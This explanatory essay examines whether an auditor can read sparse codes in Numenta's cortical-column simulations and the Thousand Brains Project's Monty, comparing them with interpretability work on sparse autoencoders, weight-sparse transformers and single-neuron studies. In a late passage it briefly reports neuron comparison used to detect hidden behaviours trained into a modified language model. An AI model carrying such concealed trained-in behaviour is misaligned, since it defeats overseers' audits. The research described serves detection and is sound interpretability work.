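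Lewis and colleagues also saved a code for each place on each object and used a classifier separate from the network to compare later activity with it. The equation for movement in their grid-cell modules also implies that, although the starting phase is random, the difference between two phases on the same object depends only on the distance and direction between the two places.

On the mug, module A's phase rises by 0.6 between the two places. With a repeat of 5 cm, that means a movement of 3, 8, 13 or 18 cm, and so on. Module B's phase rises by 0.14, which with a repeat of 7 cm means about 1, 8, 15 or 22 cm, and so on. On anything the size of a mug, only 8 cm fits both. The random start cancels out when the auditor subtracts the phases, so the bowl gives the same differences, after allowing for wrapping, and the same 8 cm.

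An auditor could repeat the subtraction for every stored place and draw the mug as a set of features at positions, much like one of Monty's graphs. The positions would be approximate, because each cell covers a small range of places. The drawing also would not identify the features. From the connections, the auditor could tell that the same ten minicolumns respond at two points on the object, but would need a record of the inputs to tell whether they stand for a rim or a handle.

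With full access, the auditor can also test a reading by experiment. If the auditor activates the location code for the supposed handle and lets the signal pass to the sensory layer, the cells that become primed show what touch input the network predicts there. This tests the stored model directly, so it could work even for objects that the network can't recognize because it has stored too many.

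An auditor needs records of where one object ended and the next began. During training, Hawkins and colleagues reset the output layer whenever they switched objects, so each code covered exactly one object. In a system without such a signal, a code of 40 stable cells might stand for a mug, half a mug or a mug on its saucer. The auditor would have to compare the code with many situations before naming it.

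### Brain-like models that keep growing

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the safety of AI modelled on the brain, expects an advanced system of this kind to have an inscrutable model of the world, because the model would be an enormous store of unlabelled entries and the system would keep inventing its own concepts as it learned. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, he argues that understanding the brain well enough to copy it is far easier than understanding it completely. He compares the easier task to knowing how to train a ConvNet, a common type of image-recognition network.

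The comparison suits Numenta's networks, whose handful of learning equations would not tell anybody which 40 cells stand for the mug.

However, Numenta's simulations are small and fully specified. The 400-object network needs at most about 1.6 million learned connections between its two layers, and Numenta released the code for both the 2017 and 2019 simulations. An experimenter can stop a network at any step, read the state of every cell, change one input and run it again. Neuroscientists studying a living cortex can do very little of this. The decoding methods above depend on this control, and they suggest that arbitrary codes are a smaller obstacle than they first appear.

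This reply works for the simulations because the experimenters invented the features and objects, so they already had a name for everything the network could learn. If a network developed its own features from camera images, an auditor could still save and compare its patterns, but might have no word for what they had in common. Byrnes's point about size also still applies, since an experiment that identifies one code among 400 may be impractical for a system with millions of concepts.

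Continued learning is a more mixed problem than his argument suggests. In the 2019 network, learning a new object adds connections without changing existing ones, so entries the auditor has already decoded should keep their meaning, although the list will become incomplete. In the 2017 network, when an output cell takes part in a new object, the learning rule weakens that cell's connections from inactive input cells, including some that older objects rely on. Recognition still stayed perfect up to 400 objects, but an auditor would have to recheck old entries as the network learned new objects.

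## What a sparse distributed code tells a reader

An auditor decodes Numenta's networks by comparing the active cells with a saved list of patterns, and either finds a listed object, such as a mug, or finds no match. A system that keeps learning will keep producing patterns that nobody has listed. How much could an auditor learn about an unlisted pattern from its bits alone?

An auditor can't always read a sparse distributed code by labeling its bits. *Sparse Distributed Representations (SDRs)*, a page on Numenta's forum, states that each bit has a meaning, so two codes with an on bit in the same position are alike in that attribute. If this were always true, an auditor could label the bits one at a time and then use the labels to read any new code. But the network in the 2017 simulation picked the cells for its object codes at random, so their bits don't have such meanings. It still recognized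 its objects very reliably, because the arithmetic behind that reliability holds whether or not the bits mean anything.

### Why random codes rarely collide

Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, describe a code by its length *n* and its number of on bits *w*. The number of possible codes is the number of ways to choose *w* positions out of *n*:

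number of codes = C(*n*, *w*) = *n*! / (*w*! × (*n* − *w*)!)

A typical HTM code has 2,048 bits with 40 on, which allows about 2.4 × 10⁸⁴ different codes. Ahmad and Hawkins compare this with the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Two codes drawn at random from this supply have almost nothing in common. Each of the 40 on bits in one code has a 40-in-2,048 chance of being on in the other, so

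expected overlap = *w*² / *n* = 1,600 / 2,048 ≈ 0.78

Most random pairs share one bit or none.

A system that has to cope with noise cannot insist on a perfect match, so it accepts any pattern whose overlap with a stored code reaches a threshold *θ*. The chance that an unrelated random code reaches the threshold is

P(overlap ≥ *θ*) = Σ C(*w*, *b*) × C(*n* − *w*, *w* − *b*) / C(*n*, *w*), summed over *b* from *θ* to *w*

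The first factor counts the ways to pick *b* shared bits from the stored code's on bits. The second counts the ways to place the remaining on bits where the stored code is off. With a threshold of 20, the term for exactly 20 shared bits makes up nearly the whole sum:

(1.4 × 10¹¹) × (4.2 × 10⁴⁷) / (2.4 × 10⁸⁴) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶

Noise could therefore replace half of a code's on bits, and the system would still practically never mistake an unrelated code for it.

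A reader can learn something from the overlap between two codes only if the codes are long and have few bits on. Ahmad and Hawkins calculate that two random 64-bit codes with half their bits on match about 60% of the time when the threshold is 16 shared on bits. In the ten-bit toy codes for the cup and the bowl, 18% of random pairs would share at least two on bits, so a reader could conclude nothing from the cup and bowl codes sharing two.

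An auditor does not need to see the whole code. If only 20 of a stored code's 40 on bits are available for comparison, and ten of them must agree, Ahmad and Hawkins put the chance of a false match below one in 10¹². When there is no noise, far fewer bits are enough. If the auditor has a list of 400 objects with random codes, one visible on bit narrows the list to about eight objects. Three visible on bits nearly always identify the object, because the chance that any other code on the list contains the same three is about 0.3%.

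*How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?* (Ahmad and Hawkins, 2016) later applied this arithmetic to neurons. It considers a population of 10,000 cells with 300 active, and a stretch of a neuron's input branch that connects to 30 of those 300. If the stretch responds when 15 of its 30 connections are active, a million such stretches could each detect a different pattern, and a new random pattern would trigger any of them only about once in a billion times. A neuroscientist who recorded from a small share of the active cells could, in principle, recognize a familiar pattern just as reliably.

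### Twenty codes at once

Recognition gets harder when a system holds several possibilities open and the auditor sees their union. If *M* random codes are active together, the expected share of bits that are on is

share on = 1 − (1 − *w*/*n*)^*M*

For 20 codes of 40 bits, this comes to 32.6%, or about 668 of the 2,048 bits. The total is less than 20 × 40 = 800 because some codes share bits. With 80 codes, about four-fifths of the bits would be on.

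Every code in the union still matches perfectly, since all its bits are on. A code outside the union could also match by chance. If a match requires all 40 of its bits to be on, the probability of a false match is approximately the fraction of the union's bits that are on, raised to the 40th power, or 0.326⁴⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The 2016 paper gives the correct formula, but the 2015 version omits a "1 −" and would make a false match almost certain.

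| Bits that must agree | False match with one stored code | False match with a union of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 40 | 4 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 30 of 40 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20 of 40 | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.016 |

A threshold of 20 matching bits almost never produces a false match against a single code, but against the union it falsely matches about one inactive code in 60. If an auditor has a list of 400 codes, 20 of which are active, requiring all 40 bits to match should return exactly those 20 objects. Requiring only 20 bits would return the same 20 and about six more that the system is not considering. The auditor needs to know roughly how many codes are active before choosing a threshold, and can estimate that number from the share of bits that are on.

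Without the list, the auditor could not recover the 20 codes from the union, because the union's 668 on bits contain more than 10⁶⁴ different sets of 40 and nothing in the pattern marks which sets are the codes.

### Recognizing a code without knowing its meaning

These calculations show that an auditor who has seen a code together with its object can recognize the code again through noise, from a small sample of its bits, or inside a union. They don't help with a code the auditor has never seen paired with an object. If the system assigned codes at random, the mug's code could just as well have gone to the stapler without changing any of the calculations. The bits of such a code don't depend on the object, so no method of analysis can identify the object from the bits alone. The auditor has to look at the connections or at a record of what the sensor was touching.

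An auditor can at least check whether a list of codes looks random by counting the bits that each pair shares. If 400 codes are random, the chance that any of their 79,800 pairs shares ten or more bits is about one in 10,000. If the auditor finds many overlaps of that size, something other than chance made the codes alike. The cause might be a resemblance between the objects, or only a wiring fault that favours certain cells.

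A system with random codes can still be legible. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) proposes an architecture for general AI in which symbols must have random sparse codes. The codes of related symbols don't need to share any bits, because the symbols are close together in a graph of links and activity spreads between them along those links. An auditor of that system could read the graph and ignore how much the codes overlap.

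### Codes that overlap by design

Other sparse codes do show something of their meaning, because somebody designed them to. An *encoder* is a program that turns ordinary data, such as a temperature or a date, into a sparse code that an HTM system can use. Purdy (2016), in *Encoding Data for HTM Systems*, sets out how to build one. His central rule is that similar inputs should have codes with high overlap. For any four inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

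overlap(*a*, *b*) ≥ overlap(*c*, *d*) exactly when distance(*a*, *b*) ≤ distance(*c*, *d*)

The designer chooses what "distance" means. For outdoor temperatures between 0 and 100°F, Purdy uses 120 bits with 21 consecutive bits on, starting at the position matching the temperature, so the code for 72° has bits 72 to 92 on.

An auditor could work out what some of these codes mean without having seen them before. Suppose the auditor knows the codes for 70° and 80° and finds an unlabelled one that shares 19 bits with the first and 13 with the second. The only whole number of degrees that fits is 72. Single bits are informative too. For example, bit 80 is on only for temperatures from 60° up to 80°.

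Purdy also describes a version that can encode an unlimited range of numbers by using a hash function, a fixed formula that assigns each on bit an apparently random position. A single bit now belongs to many widely separated temperatures, and Purdy notes that nobody could recover the original value from it. Neighbouring temperatures still share most of their bits, so the auditor's comparison with 70° and 80° would still work. Overlap can therefore carry meaning even when a person could not write down what each bit means, which the forum page's claim about "each bit" does not allow for.

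An auditor needs the specification to read even a designed code. Purdy concedes that an encoder cannot always satisfy his rule, and the thermometer breaks it for large differences. Any two temperatures at least 21 degrees apart share no bits, whether the gap is 25 degrees or 90. The designer also decides which similarities the code reflects. An encoder for pitch may give the same code to a loud note and a soft one of the same pitch. One of Purdy's encoders for position widens the area it samples as a vehicle speeds up, so the same overlap may indicate a distance of a few steps for a pedestrian and hundreds of feet for a car. An auditor who didn't know the speed would misjudge the distance.

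Designed overlap also exists only in the input code. *Enhancing Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Memory with Hardware-Accelerated Reflex Memory* (2025) explains that the encoder in an HTM system passes its output to a *spatial pooler*, which turns it into a new sparse code. Before any learning, each unit in the pooler is connected to a random set of input bits, and only the units with the most connections to active bits turn on. Ahmad and Hawkins show that slightly altering the input leaves most of the same units on. The new code therefore preserves some of the similarity between inputs, but the designer's labels for the input bits do not apply to its units.

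In HTM's next stage, its sequence memory, the overlap between two codes depends on whether the auditor counts cells or minicolumns. Sequence memory uses minicolumns much as the 2017 network does, except that earlier inputs, not the location, determine which cell fires in each. With 40 active minicolumns of eight cells each, there are 8⁴⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, ways to represent the same input in different contexts. If the cell in each minicolumn is chosen at random, two of these codes share about five of their 40 cells. An auditor could see that the input is the same by comparing minicolumns, but comparing cells would make the inputs look nearly unrelated.

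### The 2024 similarity codes for Monty

The encoders above suit numbers and dates, where a designer can define similarity in advance. It is harder to say how similar a fork is to a knife. Ramy Mounir worked on this problem as an intern at the Thousand Brains Project and presented the results in August 2024.

Mounir wanted to improve the messages that one learning module sends to a higher one. The lower module reports which object it has recognized, and if it used an arbitrary name for that object, the higher module could not treat similar objects alike. *Evidence as a Similarity Measure*, in the Thousand Brains Project's documentation, gives the example of a car, which a system should recognize whatever brand of tyres it has. In the forum discussion of his talk, *2024/08 - Encoding Object Similarity in SDRs*, Mounir describes similarity as a kind of interchangeability, meaning whether one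 object could replace another in a scene, such as a table set for dinner, without making the scene unrecognizable.

The method starts from the same kind of evidence scores used to group Monty's cutlery, boxes and cups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Monty explores a fork, and its best hypotheses score 20 for the fork, 18 for the knife and 12 for the mug. The gaps from the top score are 0, −2 and −8. The project's example maps gaps from −8 to 0 linearly onto overlaps from 0 to 41, the number of on bits in each code. The fork's code should share all 41 bits with itself, about 31 with the knife's code and none with the mug's. Each run fills in one row of a table of target overlaps. This takes almost no extra computation, because recognition already produces the scores.

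The software then looks for codes that fit the table. It gives each object a list of random decimal numbers, typically 2,048, and turns on the bits at the positions of the 41 highest. It counts the bits that each pair of objects shares and compares the count with the pair's target. If two objects share too few bits, it moves their lists closer together, and if too many, it moves them apart. After many rounds, the overlaps approach the targets. The Thousand Brains Project points out that this uses the same kind of step-by-step optimization as deep learning but is not deep learning, because there is no network with hidden weights.

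Some tables of targets have no exact solution. If the knife and the spoon each share 31 of the fork's 41 bits, they must share at least 21 with each other, even if Monty measures them as quite different. The targets may also conflict, because the knife's gap when Monty explores a fork can differ from the fork's gap when it explores a knife, but two codes have only one overlap. The fitted codes are therefore a compromise, and an auditor reading them would see similarities that come partly from the fitting.

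The published result for objects from the YCB set is a two-dimensional map of the codes, in which objects of similar structure should appear close together. The project warns that reducing the codes to two dimensions distorts the clusters, and its documentation gives no figure for how closely the overlaps matched their targets. In the forum discussion, Mounir reports that the method handled thousands of synthetic objects because it works on a small sample of them at a time. When he added objects gradually, the error rose with each addition and then quickly fell. He had not tested the harder case in which Monty learns without labels while also trying to recognize objects.

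These results show that software can fit sparse codes to a table of similarities. They are much weaker evidence that the codes would help an auditor, who could read the exact evidence gaps in the table instead of the codes' approximation of them. The fitting also gives individual bits no meaning of their own. Shuffling the 2,048 positions in the same way for every object would leave all the overlaps unchanged, so the codes would fit the table equally well. Mounir accepts this, writing, "We do not want to assign meaning to individual bits." He adds that the team is not sure overlap is a good way to encode similarity.

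An auditor's list of these codes could also go out of date. Purdy advises designers to give the same input the same code every time, because anything a system has learned about the old code becomes obsolete when the code changes. Mounir's codes change as new objects arrive. A setting limits how much they change, but a strict limit makes it harder for them to fit the new similarities.

Similarity between codes can also make false matches more common than the figures suggest. Ahmad and Hawkins assume random, uncorrelated activity in their equations, and they acknowledge that correlated codes overlap more often. They cite evidence that the cortex reduces such correlations, and they expect sparse codes to tolerate those that remain. But if a fork and a knife share 31 of 41 bits, a threshold of 20 cannot separate them, and a reader who sees only part of the pattern may not know which one is active.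 This hardly matters for a higher module that only needs to recognize a dinner table, but an auditor investigating why a robot handed a child a knife would need to identify the exact object.

Monty does not use these codes by default. In the project's forum thread *Any ongoing efforts of bring SDR to monty?*, Viviane Clay replied that nobody on the team was actively working on sparse codes. The team had tried them, along with HTM and grid cells, at the beginning of Monty, but had run into obstacles and had not since found a task that needed them. The similarity codes remain in the software as an optional learning module. The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* lists sparse codes among the components the developers left out to keep this generation of Monty easy to interpret.

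The Thousand Brains Project's *Send Similarity Encoding Object ID to Next Level & Test* proposes a follow-up experiment. Monty would learn a dinner table laid with modern cutlery and, separately, some medieval knives and plates. It would then see a medieval table setting for the first time. If the similarity codes work, it should recognize the arrangement with reasonable confidence. The page also invites people to try using the table of evidence gaps directly instead of the codes. The experiment would show whether a higher module can use the overlaps, but a person might still be unable to read them.

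### Naming codes that the auditor has not seen

One way to test whether an auditor can read the codes would be to hide some of the object names. Monty would learn the 77 YCB objects with the similarity module switched on. The auditor would then receive 60 codes with their names, the other 17 codes without names, and a shuffled list of the 17 missing names to match to them. Random guessing would get one match right on average.

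With similarity codes, the auditor could look for the named codes that share the most bits with each unnamed one. A code close to those for both the fork and the knife probably belongs to the spoon. The auditor might be unable to tell two cups of similar size apart, so the experimenters should also give credit for the right category. They should then repeat the task with 40, 20 and ten named codes. If accuracy stayed high with only ten names, an auditor could identify a large store of objects from a few known examples. If it fell quickly, overlap would help little, and the auditor would need a name for almost every code.

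Two comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. In one, the experimenters would replace every code with a random one, like those of the 2017 network, and the auditor should then get only about one match right. In the other, the auditor would work from Monty's plotted points instead of the codes. Most people could probably match nearly all 17 that way. The difference between the scores from the plots and from the original codes would measure how much readability Monty would lose if its developers replaced the plots with codes.

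The experiment should also ask the auditor about parts, such as whether each unnamed object has a handle, because overlap reduces every resemblance between two objects to one number. A mug's nearest neighbours may well be cups without handles, in which case an auditor who relied on overall similarity would get the mug wrong. To answer correctly and consistently, the auditor would have to find bits that tend to be on for objects with handles, and show that they work for objects outside the named sample. The experimenters could then fit new codes from a different random start and check whether the same bits still indicate a handle. Mounir's method does nothing to keep these bits in the same positions, so the auditor would probably have to find them again in each separately trained copy of the system.

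## Whether sparsity has made other networks readable

Nobody appears to have run the hidden-names experiment on Monty's similarity codes, or anything like it on Numenta's neural simulations. But researchers have spent years trying to make ordinary neural networks readable by making them sparse. Their results are the nearest thing to a test of whether sparsity makes a network readable, and the answer depends on which part is sparse.

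### Few active cells, few connections, one meaning

A network can be sparse in its activity, with few units on at any moment, or in its wiring, with each unit connected to few others. Neither guarantees that each unit has a single meaning, which is what an auditor would most like. Numenta's 2017 column simulation, after learning 400 objects, shows how sparse a network can be without each unit having a single meaning.

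| Property | Output layer of the 2017 network |
|---|---|
| Few cells active | Yes: 40 of 4,096, or about 1% |
| Few connections | Partly: at most 1.6 million of 9.8 million possible connections from the input layer, or about 16% |
| One meaning per cell | No: each cell belongs to about four objects on average |

With 40 cells per object, the layer can represent only 102 objects without sharing cells between them. Using ten cells per object would raise that number to 409, but such small patterns would tolerate much less noise. Each pattern therefore stands for one object, but most single cells belong to the patterns of several objects.

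### More concepts than neurons

A language model has to represent far more things than a column that has learned 400 objects. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of a network of 1,000 neurons, which could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each neuron represented one. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks get around this limit by representing each concept with its own pattern of activity across many neurons, so that concepts share neurons.

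Two neurons can carry five concepts in this way. Treat the activity of the two neurons as a point on a flat sheet, and give each concept a direction on the sheet, 72 degrees from the next. To read how strongly a concept is on, project the activity onto that concept's direction:

reading for concept *j* = activity · direction *j*

If only concept 1 is on, at strength 1, its reading is 1.00. Its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly identifies concept 1. If concepts 1 and 3 are on together, each reads only 0.19, while concept 2, which is off, reads 0.62. The scheme therefore works only if two of these concepts are seldom on at once. Each neuron also responds to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call *polysemanticity*.

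The column's output layer has ten times as many cells as objects, and objects share cells only because each one uses 40. The layer also makes different errors. A union of sparse codes may seem to include objects that are not candidates, but a real candidate never fades the way concepts 1 and 3 did above.

### A second network as translator

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to re-express the first network's activity as a small number of active *features*, chosen from a much larger set:

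features = ReLU(*A* × activity + *b*)

rebuilt activity = *D* × features + *c*

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts *A*, *b*, *D* and *c* to make the rebuilt activity match the original, with a penalty for having many features active at once. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each feature should correspond to one of the concepts that share the neurons.

Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons were the wrong units to study, because one neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In July 2024, an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread reported very significant progress on superposition and discussed the remaining obstacles.

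Later results were less favourable. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the method finds a complete list of basic features. When they moved features from a large autoencoder into a smaller one, some added information the smaller one had missed, so its list was incomplete. They then trained an autoencoder on the features of another, and many features split into simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The number and kind of units an auditor finds therefore depend partly on the autoencoder's size. Leask and colleagues still consider the tool useful and suggest picking a size to suit the task.

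Autoencoders can extract plausible features even from an untrained network with random weights, and the usual summary scores often don't show whether a feature reflects anything the network learned.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts and reported the results in its March 2025 post *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. A simple classifier trained on the model's raw activity did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt that were missing from its training examples. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a field that gave up hope of finding one true technique and started over.

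An auditor could train a sparse autoencoder on a column's activity, though nobody seems to have tried. Leask and colleagues' objection might matter little for the random codes of the 2017 network, because that network has a definite list of units, one code per object. An autoencoder trained on enough unions might recover that list without a record of training, but it could not supply the objects' names. The objection would apply to Monty's similarity codes, however. If a fork and a knife share 31 of their 41 bits, one autoencoder might learn a "cutlery" feature with two small corrections and another might learn a separate feature for each object, and both would reconstruct the codes well.

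DeepMind's result applies more directly, since an auditor with a list of saved patterns can already detect a mug even if the cells aren't readable. But a detector is little help in finding objects that nobody thought to list.

### Transformers with most of their weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, while forcing most of the connection weights to zero. They then looked for the smallest part of each model, its *circuit*, that could still do a given task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar training loss. The circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient, because the model did very badly at a task when the team removed only its circuit.

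One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit, one unit detects quotation marks of either kind and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention step then copies the opening mark's type to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. An auditor can name each part and predict what would go wrong without it.

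Making the weights sparser makes a model of a given size less capable, and Gao and colleagues had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that convert activity between the two. An auditor could then study the sparse copy, but would have to show that it works in the same way as the original.

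*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested proposed explanations of single weights in two transformers with sparse weights and, for comparison, in dense models. A substantial fraction of the remaining weights in the sparse models had explanations that held up, far more than in the dense ones. But one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation that fits one task may not fit another.

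These experiments are the best evidence that sparsity helps a reader, but they tested sparse weights, while Numenta's networks are known for sparse activity. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights led to sparser activity. They did not show the reverse, and it doesn't hold in the 2017 network, where the learning rule keeps 40 output cells on while connections accumulate. The mug alone may use 4,000 connections, from 100 input cells to each of its 40 output cells, and every new object adds more. Numenta's researchers could run a version of OpenAI's experiment by capping the number of connections per cell, then measuring how many objects the network can still recognize and how many connections an auditor must trace to find a handle.

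### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

The cat-and-car neuron came from work that Nick Cammarata helped write. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, dated 15 October 2026, he argued that he and most of the field had misread the neuron. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

He now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape shared by a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle. This explanation makes testable predictions. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a 30 October revision clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common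 feature.

According to Cammarata, early researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of the same image network, InceptionV1. He blames flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. Designers have since changed the architecture for reasons other than interpretability. In a network with those changes but the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

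Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization* as an alternative to superposition: a neuron acquires new meanings that branch off from its old ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the combination arbitrary. In another case, quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, a neuron fired for "pr", for strings of scrambled-looking characters in web addresses, and for some Bengali. When the web addresses were decoded, they turned out to contain words with "pr".

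His best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. He estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4%. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, so the 90% is not quite a share of neurons.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the claim. He thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that he also worries the labels may be incomplete. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different, even dangerous, when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's label would reveal it.

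Progress since 2023 is also hard to measure. That year, Cammarata managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. thezvi rightly objects that the 1.7% and Qwen's 90% are not directly comparable, because both the models and the standards differ. The 2023 work scored how well a written explanation predicted a neuron's activity, and a neuron can have one main meaning without passing that test.

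*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives some quantitative support to Nanda's worry about completeness. It searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together, without specifying the behaviours in advance, and found thousands, for tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of necessity and sufficiency, within at least one layer, on 10.3% of new prompts. No group that small passed on the rest. If an auditor could explain 97% of neurons, and the unexplained ones were spread evenly, a group of 128 would still contain about four that the auditor could not explain.

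In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) begin to test the claim more formally. They sort each neuron's behaviour into "modes" according to the circuits it takes part in. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers judge a description partly by whether it lets someone predict the neuron's activity, which is close to the test an auditor would want. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, since *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, in The Information, reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring the company or partnering with it.

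Support from outside Goodfire is therefore stronger evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model toward the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

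Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact was harder than reading it. They usually had to alter many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, though most of those neurons stood for something related to the fact. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Comparing each neuron in a modified model with its counterpart in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into the modified model.

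*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from the same month as Cammarata's essay, still calls polysemanticity a pervasive challenge. The evidence since then supports his narrower claim that many neurons make more sense than researchers had thought, but gives much less support to the idea that understanding neurons one at a time will explain a whole model.

Very little of this good news applies to the 2017 column simulation. Cammarata's argument depends on learning, which groups related things in one neuron because the network can treat them alike. The column simulation assigns cells to objects at random, so a cell's objects have no equivalent of the V shape to find. Looking at the cell's output does not help either, because after 400 objects about 90% of the output cells belong to two or more of them, and such a cell supports all its objects whenever it fires.

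If a future version of Monty learns its codes from experience, Cammarata's approach would be worth trying. So the auditor should first find out whether a code was learned or assigned.

### Cells that fire for one person

The best-known evidence for readable cells comes from people. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes recordings from epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One cell fired for different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other people, animals or buildings. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Researchers now call these *concept cells*.

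The label "Halle Berry" may leave out other things such a cell responds to, because a recording session has time for only about a hundred different pictures. In a 2008 article, *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues estimated that each cell responds to about half a percent of what a person can recognize. An adult recognizes perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 things, so a typical cell would respond to between 50 and 150 of them.

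An experimenter would misread the 2017 column simulation in the same way. Suppose it has learned 400 objects and the experimenter shows it only 100. About 59% of the output cells that respond to at least one of those objects would fire for exactly one and look like concept cells. If the experimenter showed all 400, the share would fall to about 8%.

De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) found in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web in the human brain* that when a concept cell responds to several people or places, the patient tends to associate them with each other. A label that names one of them therefore gives a reader a clue to the rest, unlike a label for a simulated cell.

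The cells' meaning also seems to stay the same in different situations. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe*, Rey and colleagues (2025) taught patients two stories about the same person or place. Nearly all the cells that responded to that person or place did so equally in both stories. From all the recorded cells together, the team could identify the person or place in a story, but not which story it was. In the input layer of Numenta's network, by contrast, the cells that represent a rim change with the rim's location on the object.

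However, much of the concept-cell evidence comes from the hippocampus and amygdala, which lie outside the neocortex, the part of the brain that the Thousand Brains Theory describes. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex, which is part of the neocortex, are less encouraging for reading cells one at a time. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) studied monkeys that had to remember pictures and the order in which they appeared. Many cells responded to particular combinations of picture, order and task. When the team removed each cell's preference for one kind of task from the data, they could still work out the task from the population as a whole.

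## What many copies of a model do to an audit

Having many models of the same mug could help an auditor, because a mistake in one should stand out when compared with the rest. But an auditor who can read one model still has to find and name all the others, and correct any that are wrong.

### Counting the models

In one set-up for their voting tests, Leadholm and colleagues connected eight sensors to eight learning modules. If each module learned all 77 household objects, the system held 8 × 77 = 616 object models. An auditor who spent five minutes studying a plot of each model would need about 51 hours.

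Jeff Hawkins estimates in his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains* that a human neocortex has about 150,000 columns, following the theory's convention of counting about one per square millimetre. If each column stored 400 objects, as many as Numenta's 2017 simulation could learn without errors, there would be 60 million models. One person spending five minutes on each would need about 2,500 working years to inspect them all. An auditor could inspect every model in an eight-module Monty, but would have to rely on samples and software in a system anywhere near the size of a brain.

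### Why the copies differ

In the Thousand Brains Project's tutorial *Multiple Learning Modules*, five modules each learn a mug and a banana. Each module has its own sensor. The sensors form a cross and by default cover three neighbouring regions at different resolutions and zooms. The modules build their models independently, and a short script plots the five mug models side by side. The plots show only minor differences, because each sensor passed on a slightly different view.

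These five modules all use vision, and their sensors moved together over the same two objects. Copies in a more varied system would differ much more. A touch module might store no colour, and a hearing module would store nothing shaped like a mug. Some modules might have no model of the mug.

Comparing copies can help an auditor interpret a gap in a single plot. If seven modules' models of a mug all have handle points in the same place and an eighth module's model has none, the eighth module's sensor almost certainly missed the handle.

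Software could look for such gaps by measuring the distance from each point in one copy to the nearest point in another. The auditor should then list every point that has no counterpart nearby. In the tutorial's set-up, one centimetre would be a sensible limit, because that is the modules' search radius. The average distance would be a poor guide, because it can hide a missing part. Suppose the handle makes up 5% of the mug's points, and these lie an average of two centimetres from the nearest point in a copy that lacks a handle. That would add only one millimetre to the average for the whole mug.

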